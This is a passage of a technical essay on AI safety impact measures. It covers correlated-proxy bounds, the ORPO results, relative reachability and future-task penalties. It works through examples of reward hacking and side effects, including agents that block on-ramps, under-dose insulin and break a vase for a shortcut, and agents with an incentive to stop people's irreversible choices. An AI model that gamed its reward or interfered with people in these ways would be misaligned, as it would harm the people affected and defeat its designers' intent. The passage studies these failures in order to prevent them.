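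Holding every other attribute constant can also rule out most of the benefit. In the recommendation example, diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units, so the robot can't improve the proxy and utility stays at 16. The person can do better by changing the proxy at intervals. Each time, they choose two attributes for the proxy, the one they currently care about most relative to the resources it uses and the one they care about least, and the robot holds the rest constant. The robot first trades diversity for ad revenue until both are at 5, then well-being for engagement until those are also at 5, which gives the maximum utility of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this procedure converges to the best possible state if the utility is concave and the constraint convex.

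But the omitted attributes are presumably many and unknown, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that it will remain hard to robustly keep a robot from affecting them.

### A penalty that depends only on the final state

In the usual scheme, which Krakovna and colleagues describe, the agent receives a penalty at every time step for the current deviation from the baseline. Suppose the robot moves a chair one unit aside, drives past and puts it back. It receives a penalty for each step that the chair is out of place, even though the owner comes home to an unchanged room. The total penalty for permanent damage also depends on when the damage happens. If the robot breaks the vase on the second of four steps, the penalty is three times as large as if it breaks it on the last, although the owner finds the same broken vase either way.

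Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, studied distance-impact penalties, whose size depends only on the agent's final impact. A penalty paid at every step can have this property if the agent pays for the increase in distance rather than for the distance itself. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the room at time $t$ and the room at the start, and let each step cost $\lambda (d_{t+1} - d_t)$. Over a task of $T$ steps, the intermediate distances cancel:

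$$\lambda \big[ (d_1 - d_0) + (d_2 - d_1) + \dots + (d_T - d_{T-1}) \big] = \lambda \, d_T$$

because $d_0$ is zero. The robot pays $\lambda$ when it moves the chair and gets $\lambda$ back when it returns it. For the vase, it pays $\lambda$ once, at the moment of breakage, and has no way to recover the payment short of a repair. This matches the assumption that value depends only on the final state.

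If the agent discounts later rewards, the penalty at each step must be $\lambda(\gamma d_{t+1} - d_t)$ for the terms to cancel, and the total penalty is $\lambda \gamma^T d_T$. This total shrinks as the task gets longer and vanishes if the task never ends, so a penalty of this form suits tasks that finish. Griffin and colleagues tested distance-impact penalties in gridworlds, where the penalties prevented side effects and still let the agent complete its task. They also proved bounds on the error of the resulting policies.

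### Rewards that track what people want in ordinary conditions

The starting state is a poor standard for some tasks, such as managing traffic or a patient's blood glucose, because the system is always changing. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead compares the states the agent visits with those of a reference policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving.

A designer choosing a proxy reward usually imagines some normal range of behaviour and picks a reward that tracks the real goal within it. In a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes, because the two go together when people drive normally. However, a policy that maximises average speed makes the autonomous cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

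Let $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ be the occupancy measure of the reference policy, here over pairs of state and action. Let $J(\pi, R)$ be the average of a reward $R$ under the occupancy measure of policy $\pi$. The specified reward is an $r$-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward under the reference policy is $r$, and $r$ is positive:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[ \frac{R_{\text{spec}} - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R_{\text{spec}})}{\sigma_{\text{spec}}} \cdot \frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)}{\sigma_R} \right] = r$$

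Here $\sigma_{\text{spec}}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and earning less true reward than the reference policy. Some earlier work instead assumed that the two rewards differ by at most a constant in every state. Laidlaw and colleagues found that realistic proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. Their definition of a proxy allows this as long as the reference policy rarely or never visits those states.

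To apply the definition to the delivery robot, suppose that an older, trusted controller gives up on 20% of deliveries, and takes the long route on 70% and the short route on 10%. If we treat each delivery as a single decision, these percentages are the controller's occupancy measure.

| Outcome | Share under the reference policy | Specified reward | True total if v = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up, vase intact | 20% | 0 | 5 |
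| Long route, vase intact | 70% | 4 | 9 |
| Short route, vase broken | 10% | 6 | 6 |

The specified reward averages 3.4 with a standard deviation of 1.8, and the true total averages 7.9 with a standard deviation of 1.7. Their correlation is about 0.63, which is positive because both rewards are low when the controller gives up, and this happens more often than the vase breaking. A robot that maximises the specified reward always takes the short route and earns a true total of 6, well below the 7.9 average, so this proxy leads to reward hacking. The correlation is higher than 0.63 for every other $v$ between -5 and +5, so a designer who knows only the range of $v$ can safely use 0.63.

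### The guarantee and its penalty weight

Laidlaw and colleagues proved that, for any policy that visits only states and actions that the reference policy also visits,

$$\frac{J(\pi, R) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)}{\sigma_R} \ge \frac{1}{r} \left( \frac{J(\pi, R_{\text{spec}}) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R_{\text{spec}})}{\sigma_{\text{spec}}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\, \chi^2(\mu_\pi \| \mu_{\text{ref}})} \right)$$

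The left side is the true gain over the reference policy, in standard deviations. On the right are the gain in specified reward, also in standard deviations, and a term that grows as the policy moves away from the reference. The chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \| \mu_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{ref}}} - 1\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two occupancy measures are identical. For a robot that always ends in an outcome the reference policy reaches with probability $p$, it equals $1/p - 1$, which is about 0.43 for the long route and 9 for the short one. The designer does not have to define a distance between a broken vase and an intact one, because how often the reference policy reaches each outcome determines the penalty.

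To prove the theorem, let $Z$ and $Z_{\text{spec}}$ be the true and specified rewards, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The difference $Z_{\text{spec}} - rZ$ then has mean 0 and variance $1 - r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ to $\mu_\pi$ can change the average of any function by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The gain in specified reward therefore exceeds $r$ times the true gain by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, and rearranging gives the result.

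To maximise the guaranteed gain, the agent maximises

$$J(\pi, R_{\text{spec}}) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \| \mu_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\text{spec}} \sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

The penalty weight is the standard deviation of the part of the specified reward that the true reward does not account for. It is zero when the two rewards are perfectly correlated and approaches $\sigma_{\text{spec}}$ as their correlation approaches zero.

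In the delivery example, $\lambda$ is about 1.39. Always taking the short route scores 6 minus 1.39 times 3, or about 1.8, which is less than the reference policy's 3.4. The best policy never gives up, takes the long route about 81% of the time and the short route about 19%, and scores about 3.6. Its true total is higher than the reference policy's for every $v$ in the range. If $v$ is 5, for example, the total rises from 7.9 to 8.4. It also breaks the vase almost twice as often as the reference policy. The theorem's guarantee applies to the total, and here the extra deliveries are worth more than the extra broken vases.

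Copying the reference policy gives a guaranteed gain of zero, so a policy that maximises the guaranteed gain can't do worse than the reference, but it may not do better. For every $r$ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues constructed an environment where some policy improves both the specified and the true reward without leaving familiar states and actions, yet no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero. In these environments, some of the variation in the specified reward comes from where the agent starts, which no policy can change. For every such $r$, they also constructed an environment where a positive guaranteed gain is possible, and maximising the guaranteed gain leads to the policy that is optimal for the true reward. One has to test whether a real task allows a positive guaranteed gain.

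### A tighter bound

Liu and colleagues, whose method optimises against the worst reward with a given correlation, obtained a stronger guarantee from the same assumption. Let $g$ be the gain in specified reward in standard deviations. In standard deviations of the true reward, the true gain is at least

$$r g - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\, \sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

They derived this with Lagrange multipliers, but a geometric argument is shorter. Split the standardised true reward into a part along the specified reward and a part orthogonal to it:

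$$Z = r Z_{\text{spec}} + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\; W$$

where $W$ has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy and is uncorrelated with $Z_{\text{spec}}$. Under the new policy, the average of $Z_{\text{spec}}$ is $g$, so the first part contributes exactly $rg$. The average of $W$ depends on the shift $\mu_\pi / \mu_{\text{ref}} - 1$, a function whose standard deviation under the reference policy is $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The component of this shift along $Z_{\text{spec}}$ has length $g$. By Pythagoras, the rest has length $\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$, and only this rest can affect the average of $W$. That average is therefore no lower than $-\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$, which gives the bound. Some true reward attains it, namely the one for which $W$ points directly against the rest of the shift.

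The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues is looser because it doesn't use the fact that $g$ is known. It allows for a shift that lies entirely in the most harmful direction, even when part of the shift must have gone towards raising the specified reward. With $r = 0.8$ and $g = 0.5$, the two guarantees are:

| Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed gain, Liu and colleagues | Guaranteed gain, Laidlaw and colleagues |
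|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (the least possible) | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 2 | -0.39 | -0.44 |

For example, at a divergence of 0.5 the tighter bound is $0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.6 \times \sqrt{0.5 - 0.25} = 0.1$. At a divergence of 2, the same gain in specified reward could come with a loss in true reward of about 0.39 standard deviations.

Both bounds reach zero at the same divergence, $g^2/(1 - r^2)$, or about 0.69 here, so they guarantee that the same policies are at least as good as the reference. The tighter bound gives the size of the guaranteed gain or loss more accurately, so it can rank policies differently. For the delivery policy that takes the short route 19% of the time, the looser bound guarantees an improvement of 0.33 in the true total and the tighter one guarantees 0.52, which is the actual improvement when $v$ is 5.

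### Why similar actions can lead to different states

Two policies are easier to compare by their action probabilities than by the states they visit. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) trains a virtual safe agent that learns a notion of safety independent of any task, then penalises the main agent for the distance between the two agents' action probabilities. Chatbot developers commonly add a similar penalty when they train on human feedback, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the new model's distribution of responses differs from the original model's.

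Small differences in action can add up over a long task. Suppose a reference policy has a 1% chance of bumping into the vase at each step, a new policy has a 2% chance, and the discount rate is 0.99. The KL divergence between their action distributions at each step is only 0.004, but the share of discounted time with an intact vase falls from about 50% to 34%. With chances of 0.1% and 0.2% and a discount rate of 0.999, the KL divergence is ten times smaller and the shares are almost the same. The designer can't fix this by putting a larger weight on the KL penalty in advance, because a long enough task makes the penalty negligible again.

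Laidlaw and colleagues used a construction like this to study penalties that increase with the divergence between two policies' action probabilities. Their proof covers a broad family of divergences, including KL and chi-squared. For each such penalty, there is an environment with a correlated proxy in which some policy scores better than the reference policy after the penalty but earns less true reward. In their glucose simulator, a policy learned to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy because the specified reward counted the cost of insulin. Its actions stayed close to the reference policy's, but the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

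The two kinds of penalty are equivalent in standard chatbot training, because the model gives one response to each prompt and cannot affect which prompts it sees later. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ once training covers tool use or conversations of several turns.

If the rewards do not depend on the action, the average reward depends only on how often the policy visits each state. Laidlaw and colleagues showed that their theorem still holds with occupancy measures over states alone. The penalty based on states alone is never larger than the one over states and actions, because merging all the actions in a state can remove differences between the policies but cannot create them. For example, a robot that visits the same rooms as often as the trusted policy does is not penalized for using unfamiliar movements.

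### Results in five environments

An agent cannot compute these divergences directly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), therefore trains a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. The discriminator's output estimates the ratio of the two occupancy measures. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and improving the policy on a reward that includes the estimated penalty.

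They tested it on traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a chatbot and a small gridworld. In the pandemic simulator, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the specified reward omits the political cost. For the chatbot, a large reward model stands in for the true reward and a smaller one for the specified reward. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns specified reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear watered. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, using chi-squared penalties at the best weight tested. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

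| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | -57.38 | -29.57 | -599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Reference policy | -2.28 | -12.26 | -72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Penalty on actions | -1.29 | -12.29 | -74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Penalty on states | -2.18 | -10.68 | -54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| Penalty on states and actions | -1.15 | -11.17 | -47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | -0.93 | -2.65 | -43.4 | – | 8.54 |

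Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than the reference policy. In glucose monitoring, the penalty on actions prevented the disaster but left the agent slightly worse than the reference. The penalty on states and actions closed most of the gap to an agent trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, even the best penalty in the table closed only about a sixth of that gap.

The penalty on states alone did better than the penalty on states and actions in the pandemic simulator and worse in glucose monitoring. In traffic control, the penalty on states alone barely improved on the reference policy and did worse than the penalty on actions. In the tomato task, the penalty on states and the penalty on states and actions did about equally well. So although states are what matter in theory, including actions sometimes helped in practice.

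Chi-squared penalties mostly matched or beat KL penalties, with the largest difference in the gridworld (9.17 against 6.86 for penalties on states and actions). They more heavily penalize outcomes that are rare under the reference policy. If a policy always ends in an outcome that the reference policy reaches once in a thousand tries, the chi-squared divergence is 999 and the KL divergence is 6.9. In the pandemic simulator, however, a KL penalty on states had the best result of any penalty, -10.24.

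These figures somewhat overstate the performance of all the penalties, because Laidlaw and colleagues selected each weight by the true reward it produced. As Liu and colleagues point out, a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't do this. Their own method still needs a value for $r$, so they tried several in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose and 0.4 for both the tomatoes and the chatbot.

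Liu and colleagues trained policies in the same five environments, again with five seeds each. Their max-min policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO, as one would expect from a method that optimises the worst case, and were competitive with it on the true reward. They also tested policies in traffic control and the pandemic simulator on 1,000 randomly drawn sets of feature weights at each of several correlation levels. The general max-min policy had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels. The version that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features did best at a correlation of about 0.3 in traffic and between about 0.7 and 0.9 in the pandemic simulator. But its performance fell when the worst-case reward could use features it had not seen in training, while the general version's performance hardly changed.

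### States the reference policy never visits

Both guarantees cover only policies that stay within the states and actions the reference policy visits. Liu and colleagues note that the true reward can be arbitrarily bad elsewhere, because the correlation places no limit on it there. An exact penalty would keep the agent out of these states, since the chi-squared divergence is infinite if the agent has any chance of entering one. But the discriminator only estimates the divergence. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO policies still entered unfamiliar states because the original implementation updated the discriminator too few times per round. Training it more thoroughly reduced these visits considerably.

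The discriminator detected no visits to unfamiliar states in the pandemic and glucose environments, but it may have missed rare ones. A policy's worst-case return excludes runs in which it entered unfamiliar states, and the time it spent there is reported separately. A high worst-case return therefore has to be read together with that figure.

Even a perfect penalty limits the agent to states the reference policy happens to visit. If the older controller had never taken the long route, the new robot could not take it either, and would have to break the vase or give up. Nor could it use a safe shortcut that nobody has tried, because the penalty would be infinite however good the shortcut was. In the extreme case, where the reference policy does nothing, a robot kept strictly to that policy's states could not deliver the box.

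## The case for keeping states reachable

A penalty that holds a robot to the states of a trusted policy can rule out harmless novelties as well as damage. A different standard permits any change that somebody can later undo. If the robot pushes a chair aside and the owner dislikes the result, the owner can push it back. But nobody can restore a broken vase, even if the owner turns out to want it. On this view, the robot doesn't have to know what people value, as long as they can still get it afterwards.

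The essay *hard to reverse decisions destroy option value* defines the reversibility of a decision as the inverse of the direct cost of going back. Option value is the value of being able to choose later. In the running example, suppose the owner discovers $v$ once the robot has finished, and can throw out an unwanted vase at no cost. An intact vase is then worth $v$ if $v$ is positive and 0 otherwise. If every value between -5 and +5 is equally likely, the intact vase is worth 1.25 on average, even though the average of $v$ is 0. The long route is then worth 5.25 on average, and the short one 6. If the only possible values are -5 and +5, with equal odds, the option is worth 2.5 and the long route is better by 0.5.

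The worst-case derivation of the impact penalty has to treat damage as worse than a missed improvement, and irreversibility is one reason to do so. An owner can still smash an unwanted vase that the agent left intact, but can't restore a wanted one that the agent broke.

### Measuring the way back

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x; y)}\big]$$

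where $N_\pi(x; y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. The discount rate $\gamma_r$ makes distant states count as less reachable. At 0.99, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.97, a state 100 steps away has 0.37, and a state that the agent can never reach has 0. One can compute these values recursively, since for two different states

$$R(x; y) = \gamma_r \max_a \sum_z p(z \mid x, a)\, R(z; y)$$

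where $p(z \mid x, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $x$ to $z$. Without discounting ($\gamma_r = 1$), reachability is the highest probability of ever getting to $y$. For example, if gluing the vase works 40% of the time and otherwise ruins the pieces, the intact vase has a reachability of 0.4.

The simplest penalty based on this idea is the unreachability of the baseline:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; b_t) = 1 - R(s_t; b_t)$$

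If the robot has moved a chair that it could put back in three steps, the penalty is 0.03 at a discount rate of 0.99, and zero without discounting. If it has broken a vase beyond repair, the penalty is 1 with or without discounting.

A proof in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* connects this measure to the unknown reward. Suppose the true reward lies between 0 and 1 at every step, and the agent can certainly return to the baseline state in $k$ steps. On the way back it earns at least 0, and from then on it can do as well as it could have done from the baseline. The best return it can achieve has therefore fallen by at most

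$$\frac{1 - \gamma^k}{1 - \gamma}$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and returning to the baseline state takes three steps, the loss is at most 2.97 out of a possible 100, whatever the true reward is. If the unreachability measure uses the same discount rate as the reward, this limit equals the measure divided by $1 - \gamma$. The loss reaches the limit if the true reward is 1 in the baseline state and 0 everywhere else, as long as the world can stay in the baseline state. A penalty on unreachability is therefore a worst-case penalty, like the one based on distances between states.

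### When the task itself is irreversible

An agent penalized for making its starting state unreachable receives the maximum penalty of 1 after one irreversible action. For example, a cook who breaks an egg for an omelette can't return the kitchen to its original state, and nothing the cook does afterward can raise the penalty. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, called this a "what the hell effect" because the agent no longer has an incentive to avoid further irreversible actions.

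Suppose a kitchen has ten possible states, all within reach at the start. Breaking an egg puts two of them out of reach, one of which is the starting state. A kitchen fire puts eight out of reach, including the same two. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which averages the loss over all states instead of looking only at the baseline:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; b_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s} \max\big(R(b_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

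Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. Without discounting, the two measures give:

| Outcome | States out of reach | Unreachability of the baseline | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen untouched | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Egg broken | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Kitchen on fire | 8 | 1 | 0.8 |

Suppose a careful way of cooking an omelette earns a specified reward of 10, and a hasty way that sets fire to the kitchen earns 11. Under the unreachability penalty with weight $\lambda$, the two methods score $10 - \lambda$ and $11 - \lambda$. The agent therefore prefers the hasty method at every weight, until the weight is so high that it does nothing. Under relative reachability, the scores are $10 - 0.2\lambda$ and $11 - 0.8\lambda$, so the agent cooks carefully at any weight between about 1.7 and 50.

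The gridworld in which an agent must push a box aside has the same structure. Whichever way the agent pushes the box, the agent ends up on the other side of it and can't restore the exact starting state. Unreachability is therefore 1 both for a box stuck in a corner and for a box that the agent could still move. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. Agents with the unreachability penalty pushed the box into the corner whatever the baseline, as did agents with no penalty. Agents with the relative reachability penalty nearly always took the slightly longer, safe path. Krakovna's team, like Laidlaw and colleagues, chose each penalty weight by its score on the hidden performance function.

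Relative reachability also depends on which states the agent puts out of reach, whereas empowerment depends only on how much control the agent has. Suppose an agent destroys a dish of sushi and replaces it with a vase. Its empowerment may be unchanged, so a penalty on lost empowerment could be zero. Relative reachability still penalizes the loss of every state that contains the sushi. The newly reachable states with the vase do not offset this penalty, because the formula replaces negative differences with zero.

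### The next task as the unknown

Krakovna told AXRP that the formula for relative reachability was originally somewhat ad hoc, because it matched intuitions about impact but nobody had derived it. One can derive it by considering what the agent might have to do next. Suppose the next task is to reach a state $s$ chosen uniformly at random, and the agent earns 1 on arrival, discounted by the time taken. The value of that task from state $x$ is the reachability $R(x; s)$. Relative reachability is the average value the agent has lost compared with the baseline, without letting gains on some tasks offset losses on others. In the kitchen, the agent could perform all ten tasks at the start, eight after breaking the egg and two after the fire.

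Penalizing unreachability corresponds to the most pessimistic assumption about the next task, that the agent will be asked to reach the baseline state. Breaking one egg makes that task impossible, but the agent's average ability across all tasks can still fall a long way.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, made this reading explicit. They argue that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do other things in the same environment later. If nobody would ever use the room again, it would not matter whether the vase was broken. Their agent earns an extra reward for remaining able to perform future tasks:

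$$r_{\text{aux}}(s_T) = \lambda\, D(s_T) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s_T)$$

Here $F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, and $V_i^*(s_T)$ is the discounted reachability of its goal from the current state. The factor $D$ is 1 if the current task has just ended and $1 - \gamma$ otherwise, because the method treats $1 - \gamma$ as the chance that the task ends at any step. The weight $\lambda$ serves as the penalty weight, although it multiplies a bonus.

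At each step of the current task, the algorithm draws a sample of possible goals. For each goal it simulates the best policy for reaching it from the current state, and records a reward of $\gamma^t$ if the policy arrives after $t$ steps, or 0 if it never does. It averages these rewards, multiplies the average by $\lambda D$ and adds the result to the reward for the current task. The agent never carries out the future tasks during training. If the only possible future task is to return to the starting state, the method reduces to a reward for reversibility.

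In this simple form, the agent gains by preventing other people's irreversible actions. Suppose someone is about to eat a dish of sushi, which would permanently move the world from state 0 to state 1. By stopping them, the agent keeps both states reachable. Krakovna and colleagues showed that the agent has an incentive to intervene whenever $F(0) > (1 - \gamma) F(1)$. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the incentive disappears only if the task of reaching state 1 is at least 100 times as likely as the task of reaching state 0.

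To remove this incentive, they introduced an imaginary reference agent. It starts each future task from the state that a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, would have led to by that time. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both have reached the goal. If the real agent needs $n$ steps and the reference agent needs $n'$, the credit is $\gamma^{\max(n, n')}$, which is the smaller of the two reachabilities. Saving the sushi now earns nothing, since the reference agent let someone eat it. The agent's credit falls short of the reference agent's by

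$$\gamma^{n'} - \min(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'}) = \max(\gamma^{n'} - \gamma^n,\, 0)$$

which is the term for one state in relative reachability. In a deterministic environment, the two methods therefore create the same incentives. No policy can earn more credit than the baseline policy does, so without a task the agent has no reason to depart from it. The proof does not extend to environments with chance events.

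### Results of the future-task experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in small gridworlds. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, and the agent can take the dish off the belt on its way to an unrelated goal. In Vase, the shortest path runs through a vase. Box is the box-pushing environment. Soko-coin has two versions, one with two coins to collect and two boxes in the way, and one with three of each. Collected coins disappear, so the task always involves irreversible changes, but the agent can choose whether to save time by wedging the boxes against walls.

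An exact calculation needs the distance to every goal. The researchers also trained a neural network to estimate how reachable a goal state is from the current state. The table gives the average number of interferences per episode in Sushi, and of side effects per episode in the other environments, over the last 1,000 training episodes.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
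|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for reversibility protected the vase because the agent could reach its goal without doing anything irreversible. It failed in Box and Soko-coin, where the agent lost the whole bonus as soon as it did its job. It did well in Sushi only because the belt moves whatever the agent does, so the starting state is always out of reach and the bonus is always zero.

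The exact method with a baseline avoided every side effect in the environments where it could run, but it ran out of memory with three boxes. The network could run with three boxes but still caused about one side effect per episode, a third as many as an agent with no extra reward. For the exact agents, the researchers chose the largest weight on the extra reward that still let the agent earn the full reward for its current task. For the network, they required only 90% of that reward. A designer could follow this rule without knowing the true reward.

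### Counting every state equally

In a worked example by Krakovna and colleagues, the state records only whether each of two vases is intact. Breaking one vase makes two of the four states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both makes three unreachable, for a penalty of 0.75. With more vases, each breakage still halves the number of reachable states, so the penalty for breaking $k$ vases is $1 - 2^{-k}$. The first breakage adds 0.5 to the penalty, and the eleventh adds about 0.0005. If a task requires ten irreversible changes, the penalty therefore gives the agent little reason to avoid another, and the "what the hell effect" gradually returns.

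The penalty does not depend on what the objects are worth. In a room with one vase and one match, striking the match adds a penalty of 0.5, the same as breaking the vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight in the sum, perhaps learned from human feedback. Krakovna mentioned on AXRP that the measure can also use sets of states. If these sets represent goals such as "vase 1 is intact" and "vase 2 is intact", all weighted equally, every broken vase adds the same penalty. Both remedies require someone to say which differences between states matter.

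Armstrong (2019) argued in *Reversible changes* that whether a change is reversible depends on what people value. A robot can save time by running through a shallow pool and kicking a bucket of water into it. If people care only about the amount of water, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If an industrial process needs the exact balance of salts in the water, reversing the change takes a lot of work. If the water comes from the last bath that somebody's late husband took, nobody can reverse it. The robot could leave the bucket alone to be safe, but it could do almost nothing if it applied the same rule everywhere, because almost every action is irreversible for somebody with unusual enough values.

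Krakovna replied in the comments that the designer can use the penalty weight to set how much the bucket matters compared with the task. If the robot has to put out a fire on the far side of the pool, the designer can set a low weight. Weights on states can account for how much the water matters in itself, and an agent might infer them from the way people have arranged the room. Krakovna claimed that a reachability penalty needs less information about human preferences than learning all of them would, and Armstrong agreed.

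A related remedy is to describe the state in a way that leaves out trivial differences. On AXRP, Krakovna suggested making the description as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference that matters to the human reward function, and thought separate weights might then be unnecessary.

In a large environment, the agent may also be unable to restore any state exactly. Krakovna and colleagues therefore define a version that gives partial credit for similar states. A state at distance $\delta$ from the target counts as $e^{-\delta}$ instead of 0. If the robot can return a chair to within 0.01 units of its old position, the chair counts as about 99% restored. However, the designer again has to choose how to measure the distance between states.

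### The cost of the calculation

Relative reachability requires a number for every pair of states. A room with 20 breakable objects and 100 places where a robot can stand has about 100 million states, which make about 10 quadrillion pairs. In the first experiments, the agent kept a table of pairs and updated it after every move. After moving from state A to state B, it recorded that every state known to lead to A could reach every state known to be reachable from B. This method works only in a small, deterministic world.

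Krakovna and colleagues proposed using a set of representative states, and the network in the future-task experiments is a step towards this. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) does not use pairs of states. It trains a potential function, which tends to rise when a transition is hard to reverse, and penalises the agent for the expected rise. Easily reversible transitions should leave the potential unchanged on average and so incur no penalty.

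Other later work estimates only whether the agent can return, not how many states it has lost. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), an agent learns from labelled examples which states are irreversible, then trains to avoid them. Every state that follows an irreversible one is also irreversible, so a person can label a whole record by finding the first irreversible state. They could find it among 100 steps with about seven judgements by repeatedly halving the stretch they search. These labels don't show how much was lost, so the broken egg and the burnt kitchen get the same one.

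*Learning to Undo* (2025) finds several weaknesses in an earlier approach that trains a classifier to predict whether a transition can be reversed. The classifier looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so it can miss a longer way back. The approach also uses a single threshold everywhere to determine which actions are acceptable, and the designer has to retune it for each environment. The newer method updates its estimate of reversibility as the agent learns, over a horizon that the designer can change without retraining, and adds an explicit rollback operation for undoing a damaging move. Rollback is easy in a simulator that can restore a saved state, but it cannot repair physical damage such as a broken vase.

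Relative reachability has mostly been tested in gridworlds. Later tests in larger environments used attainable utility, which Krakovna regards as a variation on the same idea. In 2021, Krakovna told AXRP that researchers still lacked basic tests in more realistic settings, such as whether an agent walks around the vases in a simulated room. Krakovna nevertheless expected the best eventual impact measure to involve a change in the available options.

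### Reaching a state and benefiting from it

A state that can be reached quickly may still be expensive to reach. If a craftsman can mend the vase in 20 steps, the intact vase has a reachability of 0.82 at a discount rate of 0.99, whether the repair is free or costs more than the vase is worth. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that their measure accounts for time but not for other losses along the way, and suggest adding a term for these. A more general approach is to measure how well the agent could achieve arbitrary goals, as attainable utility does.

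Some harms leave every state reachable. A robot that plays loud music all night, for example, can keep the neighbours awake without putting any state out of reach. Krakovna noted in 2018 that people might care about such effects, and that a complete measure might have to combine relative reachability with other considerations.

Who can reach a state also matters. Relative reachability and the future-task method both count what the agent itself could do next. A robot that leaves with the only key to a workshop can still return and unlock the door, so it keeps almost all of its own options, but everyone else is locked out. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) includes other agents by adding a share of their expected reward to the acting agent's own.

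In one gridworld, two agents each have to make a box in a factory that has a single key. If the first agent gives the second agent's reward a weight below about 0.011, it leaves with the key and scores -24, while the second cannot finish and scores -123. At weights between about 0.011 and 1, the first agent returns the key on its way out. The scores are then -25 and -33, so the first agent loses 1 point and the second gains 90. Above a weight of 1, the first agent lets the second go first, which swaps their scores and leaves the total at -58.

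This approach requires more information than counting states does. The agent needs a probability distribution over what the others want and can do, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how it could get a realistic one.

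## The case for preserving the ability to achieve goals

A robot that takes away the only key to a workshop hardly changes the room, but the owner can no longer get in. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argues that impact is something that happens to agents. On this view, an event has a large impact on people if it greatly changes how well they can get what they want, even if the world stays almost the same. Turner's method for limiting impact, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a set of goals.

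### Impact on agents

Turner (2019), in *Deducing Impact*, gives the example of a traffic jam, which matters a lot to commuters who are running late but not to anyone else. The cars are in the same places for everyone, so their positions alone cannot explain why people judge the jam differently.

Some events matter only to agents with particular values. Turner imagines robots that care only about pebbles, and whose triumphs and disasters would not matter to humans. Other events, such as losing one's sight, are a setback for almost any goal. In *Value Impact*, Turner calls this second kind objective impact. It is objective only with respect to values, since it still depends on where the agent is. For example, a locked door hinders only the person behind it, but it does so whatever that person wants.

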